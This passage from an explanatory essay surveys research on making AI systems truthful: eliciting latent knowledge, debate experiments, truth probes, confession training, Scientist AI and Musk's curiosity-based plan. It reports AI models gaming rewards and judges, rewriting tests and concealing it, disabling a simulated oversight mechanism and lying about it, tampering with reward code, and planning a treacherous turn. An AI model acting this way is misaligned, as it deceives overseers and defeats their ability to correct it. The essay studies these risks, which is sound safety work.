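The predictor seems to have the missing information, because it must somehow represent the swap to predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, in which people can tell what happened, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

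Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* identifies what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. Here are their answers to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human's own answer |
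|---|---|---|---|
| A guard stops the thief in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks out with the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows can serve as training data. Both reporters get all of them right, so they earn the same reward and training can't favour either. If some cases like the last row are included by mistake, with the human's answer as the label, the human simulator earns more reward. With 1,000 labelled cases, 10 of them wrong in this way, it would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990.

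Asking the system whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that answers "Yes" when it is only calculating what the questioner is likely to believe.

Nobody has shown that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter the training would produce. Still, pre-trained models did something similar when they repeated the myth about cracking knuckles, because they were predicting what people would write.

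### Better labels and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it would fail. They reject a method if the breaker finds one coherent failure, however unlikely. Their objections therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

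One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. If the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one of them, the observers may not think of it, and a reporter that simulates them would then get the label wrong. A reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

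AI assistants could teach people that physics, and debate between AI systems might keep the assistants honest. The breaker replies that training may discover patterns with less computation than it would take to explain them. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Even if debate worked perfectly, the predictor could have learned patterns that the debaters couldn't put into human terms with a reasonable amount of computation.

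Developers could instead penalise complexity to make the human simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty might favour the translator. However, the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

Training could also require the reporter to answer as early as possible in the predictor's computation, before the predictor has worked out the final footage. This seems to favour the translator, since the diamond's fate comes before the pictures of it, but what people will believe can be settled even earlier. Suppose a thief rigs the camera on Monday and decides on Tuesday whether to steal the diamond. By Monday night it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will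 be. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can therefore answer a day sooner than the translator.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computation, because a reporter that honestly translates what the predictor knows can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They couldn't rule out that well-chosen training questions would make honesty the strategy that needs the least computation.

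### Strategic delusion

A developer might reward honesty rather than truth, so that the system at least says what it believes. Evans and colleagues warn that the system can satisfy this by changing its beliefs instead of its statements. They call this *strategic delusion*.

Suppose the mattress shop keeps rewarding its assistant for sales, but deducts 6 points whenever the assistant says something it doesn't believe. The sale rates are the same as in the first example.

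| What the assistant believes about back pain | What it tells customers | Sales | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved a cure | Doctors have proved a cure | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody has proved a cure | You can return it within 100 nights | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Doctors have proved a cure | Doctors have proved a cure | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If the assistant's beliefs stay accurate, the penalty works and customers hear about the refund. But an assistant that sincerely believes in the cure scores highest, so training that can alter beliefs favours that belief.

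False beliefs usually lead to bad decisions. This one doesn't make the assistant worse at selling, because what doctors have proved doesn't affect which statement sells best. Strategic delusion is therefore most likely about facts that matter to the listener but don't affect the speaker's score.

Evans and colleagues think training could produce such beliefs by accident if it rewards both honesty and false statements. A developer could also instil them on purpose, or a system might adopt a belief only while it needs to state it. The prosecutors trained on Old Bailey cases came to accept more of their own inventions as fact. This fits the worry, although nobody had rewarded them for honesty.

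For this reason, Evans and colleagues prefer to judge what a system says rather than what it believes. They propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The deluded assistant would fail this standard. But someone has to judge the statements, and a poor choice of judge could allow censorship or entrench today's mistakes.

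### How a debate can expose a lie

A judge who can't assess an answer alone might manage with help from an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems:

1. Both see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
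4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each better at winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly.

Irving and colleagues illustrate how a debate can settle a question that would take very long to work through. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, argue over how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. Bob asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. There are 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 2 from 9 to 16, so to reach 7 she must lie about at least one half. She says 4 and 3. Bob picks the upper half and asks her to split it again. After four splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that it isn't.

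Each split halves the range, so twenty splits narrow a range of about a million numbers to one. The judge adds some small numbers and tests one number for primality, instead of testing a million.

The general result comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a problem requires. A judge with limited time who sees only an answer and the evidence for it can settle questions in the class NP. With optimal debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could solve with limited memory and unlimited time. Most researchers think PSPACE is much larger than NP.

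That theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computation is limited too.

Human judges are less reliable than the judge in the theorem. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, or may not follow arguments about concepts they lack. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose questions with a tempting wrong answer and found that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On such questions, the judge may already favor the lying debater's answer when the debate begins.

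The evidence must also be reliable. In an early test of debate, two AI systems revealed pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, each trying to convince an image classifier which digit it was. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a hidden coin landed heads. The owner of the vault is in the same position when the only evidence is footage from a camera that someone may have rigged.

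### Does debate help the judge?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, one debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. A tool marked each quotation that really appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

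For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Others saw only the question and the two answers.

| | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The most important finding is that selecting for persuasion made the judge less accurate when an adviser argued unopposed, but more accurate when debaters argued against each other. Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make both advisers and debaters more persuasive, choosing the arguments that a model predicted the judge would like. More persuasive advisers lowered the judge's accuracy because those arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one. Debate reversed this effect even though the selection process had no information about which answer was true.

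This result may depend on the set-up, because the debaters' only advantage was a text they could quote, and quotations are easy to check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies in which debaters had no private information. In those studies, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate, and one study found that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

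Carro and colleagues then ran a test closer to the intended use. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants picked the true statement over a false one 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. A single adviser did not significantly change accuracy.

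An accuracy of 57.6% is modest for a training signal, since guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy began below 50% partly because the researchers had chosen topics on which about half of the participants held a mistaken general belief. Groups that combined their votes, with some votes counting more than others, did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

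Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These models already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer wrong answers for a debate to correct and more right ones for it to overturn. In groups of similar AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong one did.

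It's also unclear whether the truth will keep its advantage as models improve. Jones and colleagues found that the truth had a smaller advantage when the persuaders were AIs than when they were humans, and suggest that it may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. However, they studied persuaders without an opponent, a setting where Khan and colleagues also found that persuasiveness hurts.

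### Training on the outcome of debates

These studies had a judge evaluate debates but didn't train the debaters by reinforcement learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, added that training. The model being trained solved mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed model acted as judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

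In ordinary training, the judge saw the solution and voted eight times on whether it was right. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, who attacked the solution before the judge voted. If 6 of the 8 votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, much as the proxy score kept rising in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. With a critic, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% in a model trained on the correct answers.

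Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key, though the gap was under five points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop.

The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers think this probably happens by default. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team from the same year. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

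A larger gap in ability between the model and its judge makes this harder. When the researchers weakened the judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, although an extra round of debate offset this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of contest between an AI system and a weaker overseer. At a given gap in ability, debate gave the overseer the best chance, but the overseer's chances fell in every contest as the other system became stronger.

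Debate also faces a theoretical obstacle, the *obfuscated argument*. A debater might present a proof with thousands of steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. In the prime-number debate, Bob always knew which half contained the lie, but here he would have to guess. Carro and colleagues list a 2025 protocol designed to reduce this problem.

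### Looking for truth inside the model

If a model represents what is true, developers might be able to read that from the model directly, without needing a judge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to do this without using any correct answers. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe then turned the model's internal activity for each version into a probability that the version was true.

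Let p₁ be the probability for "Yes" and p₂ the one for "No". The researchers adjusted the probe to minimise

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term is small when either probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

| p₁ ("Yes") | p₂ ("No") | Loss |
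|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.71 |

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly. They also stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly. The probe sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so someone has to check a few examples. The top two rows of the table show this minor limitation.

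*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes a more serious limitation. The paper proves that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, the probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 for every question that mentions a bed and 0 for every other question, and do the reverse for "No". The two probabilities would always add up to 1, but they wouldn't depend on which answer was correct.

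Real probes made this kind of mistake. When the researchers added one of two random words to the end of each prompt, probes could end up detecting the word. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, they could end up detecting her opinion, much as the human simulator reports what a person believes. Alice's beliefs are usually as consistent as the truth, so a consistency test can't distinguish the two.

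Developers can instead train a probe on questions with known answers, but it may learn what well-informed people believe, because that fits the answers equally well. Even a good probe can become unreliable once it is part of the reward, as Fel and colleagues found with their probe for cheating. No probe can detect an error that the model doesn't represent.

A related method changes the model's internal activity as well as reading it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* compares a model's activity on prompts that encourage honesty with its activity on prompts that encourage dishonesty. It then adds the main difference while the model is answering, most strongly in the middle layers. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's honesty score on MASK from 20.8 to 38.0 without further training.

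This strategy gave the best score of the three compared in six of seven small models. Adding the difference at a single layer sometimes lowered the score, in one Qwen model from 27.0 to 24.4. A score of 38 is still poor. The method can help a model report what it believes, but it doesn't correct false beliefs.

### A separate reward for owning up

Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI took another approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After the model answers, it is asked for a *confession*, a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer.

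The separation matters because a single reward would discourage honesty. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the tests and earns 1 point when they pass. If confessing cancels that point, the agent earns 1 for hiding the rewrite and 0 for admitting it. If confessing earns a separate point, the agent still earns 1 for hiding the rewrite but 2 for admitting it. The separate reward doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to cheat, but it gives the agent a reason to tell the user.

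The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have kept quiet about more than one in five of those violations. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the model's candour came from what it had already learned.

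A judge also grades the model's confession, so the model could try to game that too. The researchers assume that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to satisfy the judge, because the model already knows what it did, whereas a cover story has to fit everything the judge can see. They say their results partly support this assumption, particularly for serious misbehaviour.

The assumption is weakest when an agent has used a trick that the judge can't recognise, because a confession that leaves out the trick then scores as well as one that includes it. A model can also overdo its confessions, like the agents that gamed Anthropic's honesty reward with disclaimers. And a model can confess only to what it regards as a breach, so if it sincerely believes that a forbidden shortcut was allowed, its confession will be honest but won't alert the user to the breach.

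### Explaining what people say instead of imitating it

All of these methods start with a model that has learned from human text and perhaps from human approval. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what the model learns. Its "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighting each theory by its probability. Nobody would reward the system for the effects of its answers, so it would have no reason to prefer an answer because people liked it or because it led them to buy something.

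In this design, a sentence on the internet is something to explain. Suppose the data include many advertisements saying that a mattress cures back pain, and that no clinical trial has found any such effect. A system that imitates text learns that the claim is common and may repeat it. A Scientist AI would compare theories, as in this invented example:

| Theory | Initial probability | Chance of seeing the adverts | Chance of no successful trial |
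|---|---|---|---|
| It cures back pain, and sellers say so | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| It doesn't, and sellers say so because the claim sells | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The advertisements are equally likely under both theories, so even a thousand of them are no evidence for either. The missing trial is 90% likely under the second theory and 20% likely under the first. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cure falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

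The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a trained system that works like this. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea. The real task is far harder than the table suggests, because the system would have to invent the theories itself and could only approximate their probabilities.

The plan also has to deal with the problem of the diamond. The vault's predictor had no goals either, and it predicted the footage perfectly, but it was hard to get a truthful answer out of it in words that people understand. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar method, in which people adopt whatever theory predicts best, and object that the best theory might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond". A physicist's equations for every particle in the vault would predict the footage, but someone would still have to work out which particles are the diamond.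 A Scientist AI could avoid this by stating its theories in ordinary sentences, but training would then have to ensure that it used those sentences to mean what people mean by them.

### Where each method gets its ground truth

| Method | What stands in for the truth | A falsehood that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge's verdict after hearing both sides | One whose flaw the opponent can't find or the judge can't follow |
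| Probes without labels | Agreement between a statement and its denial | Any consistent set of opinions |
| Confessions | A judge model's assessment of the work | A breach that the judge can't see or the model doesn't recognise |
| Scientist AI | Observations that its theories must predict | A claim that fits everything anyone has observed |

Debate has the best experimental support of the four, and its results are strongest where the judge could check something directly, such as a quotation. Checking answers against observations has an advantage over relying on any judge, because a judge can be flattered or out-argued. But this favours the truth only when a falsehood would lead to different observations. Footage of a vault, for example, looks the same if the real object has been replaced with a perfect fake.

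The owner could open the vault and test the diamond after one plan in a hundred. This would be expensive, but it would produce some labels that don't depend on the footage. Christiano and colleagues agree that such labels would give the direct translator an advantage over a reporter that simulates someone watching the screen. But a reporter that predicts what an inspector would find would also match these labels, and it would be wrong whenever a fake was good enough to fool the inspector.

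## Would a truthful system pursue the goals its makers intended?

Suppose one of these methods worked, and the owner of the vault could ask about the diamond and always get a true answer. He could then reject any plan that would lose it. But he would still have to think of the right questions, and the system would still search for whatever plans scored best on its objective. Truthfulness limits what a system says, but the system can still pursue almost any goal.

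### A loyal liar and a truthful thief

Evans and colleagues use two examples to show that truthfulness and intent alignment are different properties. In the first, a system is aligned with a principal who wants to deceive others. If the owner of the mattress shop wants customers to believe the back-pain claim, an assistant trying to do what he wants will make that claim.

In the second, a system has the objective of maximising its principal's bank balance while remaining truthful. The principal cares about other things besides money and would object to theft, but the system could raise the balance by stealing from other people's accounts. Some invented figures show how little the truthfulness requirement might change:

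| Plan | Gain | Needs a false statement? | Would the principal approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell mattresses with true claims | £1,000 | No | Yes |
| Hack into strangers' accounts | £50,000 | No | No |
| Trick a bank clerk into transferring strangers' money | £60,000 | Yes | No |

Without the requirement, the system tricks the clerk. With it, the system hacks the accounts, and the strangers lose £10,000 less.

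One remedy is to add more rules. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a safe AI needn't share humanity's long-term goals exactly, as long as it is strongly motivated to refuse certain actions. Someone who follows a rule against lying will refuse to lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. Similarly, a principal who wants a system to make money without committing crimes must give it both instructions, and the system must be motivated to follow both.

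Carlsmith accepts that such rules conflict with the goal, since a system that can't break the law will find it harder to make money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes what could go wrong. Suppose a system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. The more new ways of making money it can invent, the more of them will probably meet its standard of honesty but not ours.

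### How each property could help with the other

Evans and colleagues nevertheless expect progress on either problem to help with the other, though they call these ideas particularly speculative. If developers could align a system with any principal, they could choose one who values truthfulness. The system would then try to be truthful, although it might still make mistakes. A partial solution to alignment would also help, because most people and institutions value honesty and don't want powerful agents to deceive them.

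Going the other way, truthfulness alone is a poor guarantee, because silence satisfies it and a trivial mistake in an extremely useful answer violates it. Evans and colleagues therefore consider a system that is both truthful and informative, and shares everything relevant that it knows. Its principal could ask it two kinds of question:

- Which action would I most prefer if I could see the result and think about it for a long time under good conditions?
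- Which action would best satisfy my preferences, especially my preference to remain in control?

Developers could then train another system to act on the answers. If these questions were too vague, the principal could ask what each plan would lead to and judge the consequences himself. In the bank example, he would learn that strangers were about to lose their savings, and he could reject the plan.

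Truthful answers could also expose a *treacherous turn*, in which a system whose goals differ from its principal's behaves well until nobody can stop it from seizing power. The principal could ask whether the system would, in any situation, knowingly do something he would disapprove of if he knew the facts. A system planning a treacherous turn should in some sense know that the answer is yes, because its plans for later are the reason it is behaving well now, so it could not answer no without lying.

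### What true answers can leave out

A truthful system can hide something most easily by saying nothing. If the system normally answers everything, a principal can treat a refusal as a warning. A refusal is a weaker warning if the system also refuses for harmless reasons, such as protecting a customer's privacy.

A system can also choose which truths to tell. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about a plan, half of them favourable, and the principal has time to hear five. Of the 15,504 possible sets of five facts, 252 contain only favourable ones, so a random choice would produce such a one-sided report less than 2% of the time. But if training rewards reports that lead to approval, the system can learn to give a one-sided report every time.

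Developers could also try to forbid misleading selections of facts. But almost any statement will make some of the listener's expectations more accurate and others less so. A customer who hears about the 100-night refund may correctly expect to get her money back and wrongly infer that few people ask for it. No speaker can prevent every false inference, so the system would have to identify the ones that matter to her, which requires information about what she values. Developers would therefore need to solve a good part of alignment to make a strong enough rule against misleading people work.

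People will also fail to think of some questions. One sensible response is to ask the system what they should be asking, and whether they would regret acting on any of the answers. I would be surprised if this were useless, but it has the same difficulty, because the system has to correctly predict what a person would regret.

A system may also be unable to describe itself accurately. Evans and colleagues point out that it may have many interacting parts and little insight into them. To train it to tell the truth about itself, people may first need tools for checking its answers against what is happening inside it.

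Many harmful actions require no speech. Evans and colleagues argue that statements are comparatively easy to monitor. Simple software can pick out the sentences in a system's output, sort them by topic, compare some with known facts and send others to human checkers. The system can't avoid these checks by inventing a new language, because people wouldn't understand it. But people don't have to understand how a system controls a swarm of drones, runs a city's power grid or arranges a newsfeed for a billion users, and checking those actions may take a second sophisticated system. Truthfulness is therefore easier to enforce than safety, partly because it covers much less.

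### Bad plans that people honestly approve

Suppose developers solved all of this and eliminated deception, then trained a system to propose plans, rewarding it when people approve and letting them veto anything they dislike. Training would still favour the plans that appeal to people most, including those that appeal for bad reasons.

King Midas knew what gold was when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, but he didn't think about food. Real mistakes are usually less obvious. People become attached to a plan and play down its problems, or judge it by a respectable measure that leaves out something they care about. They may also fail to ask about an effect they would have recognised at once as important.

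Approval is even less reliable when a plan leaves some decisions for later. The owner of the mattress shop might agree to let his assistant revise the shop's aims every month based on what it has learned. The assistant could report each revision honestly, and each could seem reasonable given the one before. Yet after five years, the shop might be pursuing aims he would have rejected at the start.

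A plan can be bad even if well-informed people sincerely approve of it, because approval at one moment is only part of the evidence about what they value. Other evidence includes their behaviour, what they enjoy, what they would think after reflection and what they later regret. These usually agree fairly well with approval, but selecting plans for immediate approval can make them disagree, just as selecting answers for high ratings can make the ratings a worse measure of accuracy. In Liang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, misleading people with true statements was the habit that most damaged their purchases after training.

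This problem is more serious when the optimisation pressure or the stakes are higher. Someone who asks an honest system to compare two mortgages applies little pressure and will probably make a better choice with its help. The danger is greater when developers search thousands of plans for one that people will approve, or when nobody can reverse the chosen plan. Even then, eliminating deception would help a great deal, because people would be judging the plan the system actually intended to carry out.

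### Musk's truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk claims that an AI devoted to finding the truth would spare humanity. In April 2023 he announced a project called TruthGPT. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk is working on a ‘truth-seeking’ rival to ChatGPT* (2023) quotes him as saying that such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". That July, Metz and McBride's *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023) reported on his new company, xAI, whose mission is to "understand the true nature of the universe". According to Dezeen, he presented the AI's curiosity as an alternative to programming it with morality.

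Musk's proposal is about seeking the truth rather than telling it, and the two can conflict. For example, psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers to learn how people behave.

Musk gave his fullest defence in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Understanding the universe requires intelligence, so a system with this goal will want intelligence to survive and spread.
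2. A curious system will want to see what becomes of humanity.
3. Eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, and would destroy the information that humanity provides.

The third step is the strongest because it answers an obvious objection. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient means of producing truths. Musk can reply that a system with the resources of a galaxy would lose almost nothing by leaving people alone.

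However, the system would have to prefer free humanity to every other use of the same resources, and Musk mostly compares humanity with rocks and identical robots. Patel asked why an AI wouldn't turn people into something more interesting. If one more identical robot adds little information, as Musk argues, the eight-billionth person may also add little to what the first million provide. A curious system might keep only a small population, or keep people in conditions that suited its experiments.

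Patel also pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected areas for them. That is some evidence that intelligent beings can value less intelligent ones, but people have also destroyed much of the chimpanzees' habitat, and few humans would want to live in a reserve.

Musk told Patel that these are only probabilities, and that humans won't be able to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying that he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but that this doesn't seem realistic. His best defence is therefore that, if control is impossible, a system that finds people interesting may be safer than one that doesn't. Yet he also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness,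 which he would hardly need to do if that goal followed reliably from the mission.

### What reality can and cannot check

Musk also argued that an AI can't discover new physics or build a working rocket without rigorously seeking the truth, since a rocket with a design mistake will blow up. Patel replied that Nazi and Soviet physicists made discoveries too. Musk said that many of them were trapped in systems they didn't believe in, and cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had nearly been executed for wanting to go to the moon rather than build weapons. But von Braun did build weapons, and his understanding of rockets was useful to whoever controlled his work.

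The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth as a means to other goals from valuing it for itself. Building a successful rocket requires only the first, and almost any goal gives a system reason to value truth in that way. A successful rocket therefore doesn't show that its engineer will care about discovering truths for their own sake, let alone about the people who might be interesting to study.

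Patel then raised reward hacking. If a future AI designs an engine that no human can fully check, it might earn its reward by lying about the design. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier". A test can verify the engine's thrust whatever the designer claims, but it doesn't settle whether the designer has told people everything the engine does. As Patel said, although an AI can't fool physics, it can fool our ability to tell what it did.

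The most persuasive part of Musk's case concerns honesty rather than curiosity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep its nature secret from them. Musk's interpretation is that HAL concludes it must deliver them dead, and he draws the lesson that people should not make an AI lie. Anthropic's finding that training a model to cheat can also lead it to sabotage supports a weaker version of this lesson, though the film itself is not evidence. The finding gives developers a reason not to reward dishonesty, but it is not evidence that curiosity would make a system kind.

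A company's mission also doesn't determine what its models learn. Musk's prediction is explicitly about a Grok that adheres to the mission, but Grok 4.7 cheated often on CheatBench. When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk described tools for looking inside a model and tracing a mistake or an attempted deception to the stage of training that caused it. Those tools would be useful whatever goal the developers had chosen.

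### Truth among the things an objective can omit

A reward that leaves out truth is an incomplete objective, and rewards can leave out many other things people value. The first three rows below use hypothetical examples from Ngo and colleagues, and the last uses the truthful thief.

| What earns the reward | A harmful way to earn it | What the reward omits |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the stock market | Placing fake orders to manipulate prices | The law and the stability of markets |
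| New scientific findings | Falsifying data | Truth |
| Widely used software | Making it addictive | Users' welfare |
| A higher bank balance | Hacking strangers' accounts | The strangers' consent |

Adding truth to the second reward would stop it from favouring falsified data, but a system could still obtain true findings by experimenting on people without their consent. A reward that also required consent might still leave out side effects, such as pollution from the laboratory. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, optimising some of the things people value can sacrifice the rest, and this applies even when truth is among the things optimised.

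Falsehood, however, is unusual in that it can hide the other omissions, because people often learn about them from the system itself. Suppose a system has 100 harmful shortcuts, and in each round of correction developers remove half of those they know about. If the system reports all of them, about 3 remain after five rounds. If it conceals 40, the number of known shortcuts falls from 60 to about 2, but about 42 remain in total, some 95% of them concealed.

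Ngo and colleagues describe a problem in which penalising bad behaviour rewards behaviour that is bad in subtler ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory example of concealment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it when confronted. Honest answers would have let people correct the original misbehaviour.

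Tolerating small falsehoods may also lead a model to tamper with its feedback more directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models in settings that offered easy ways of gaming the reward, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models then occasionally tampered with their own code to change the reward. The experiment shows that this progression is possible, but not that it is typical.

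A system can undermine correction without making false statements. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which people's feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grabbing the ball. It made no statements, so no rule about statements would have applied. A system that resists being switched off also prevents correction. Where people can measure an effect independently, as with sensors on a motorway, a false report does less harm. Truthfulness matters most for correction when the system's account is the main evidence people have.

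### Learning the goal of being convincing

Ngo and colleagues also explain how mistaken feedback could affect a system's goals as well as its individual answers. They assume that, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Human raters sometimes have false beliefs, and reward answers that fit those beliefs.
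2. In such cases, a convincing falsehood earns more than the truth. Elsewhere, a true answer can earn a high reward because it convinces the raters.
3. The goal of convincing people therefore predicts reward more consistently than the goal of telling the truth, so training may favour it.

This resembles the choice between the two reporters in the vault, but a goal can affect far more than answers to familiar questions. A system that has learned to convince people might apply that aim to new subjects, longer tasks and larger audiences. Besides choosing its words carefully, it might, for example, arrange for people to see only evidence that supports its claims.

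Greater ability could strengthen the effect, because a system must notice the raters' errors before it can exploit them. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts contained examples with consistently false labels. Smaller language models often ignored the labels, while larger ones detected the pattern and produced more falsehoods. The larger models were following a pattern in the prompt rather than learning a lasting goal, so the experiments are evidence about the ability to notice errors, not about the goal of exploiting them.

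The argument's weak point is the condition "other things being equal". Raters may be wrong too rarely for the difference in reward to matter much, and a habit of answering truthfully may be simpler than predicting what each rater believes. Carlsmith notes that models learn human concepts such as honesty early, during pre-training, which makes their motivations more likely to be built from those concepts. Ngo and colleagues regard it as an open question how far existing models plan towards internal goals. Their argument gives a good reason to worry about systematic errors in feedback, but it doesn't show that any present system has the goal of being convincing.

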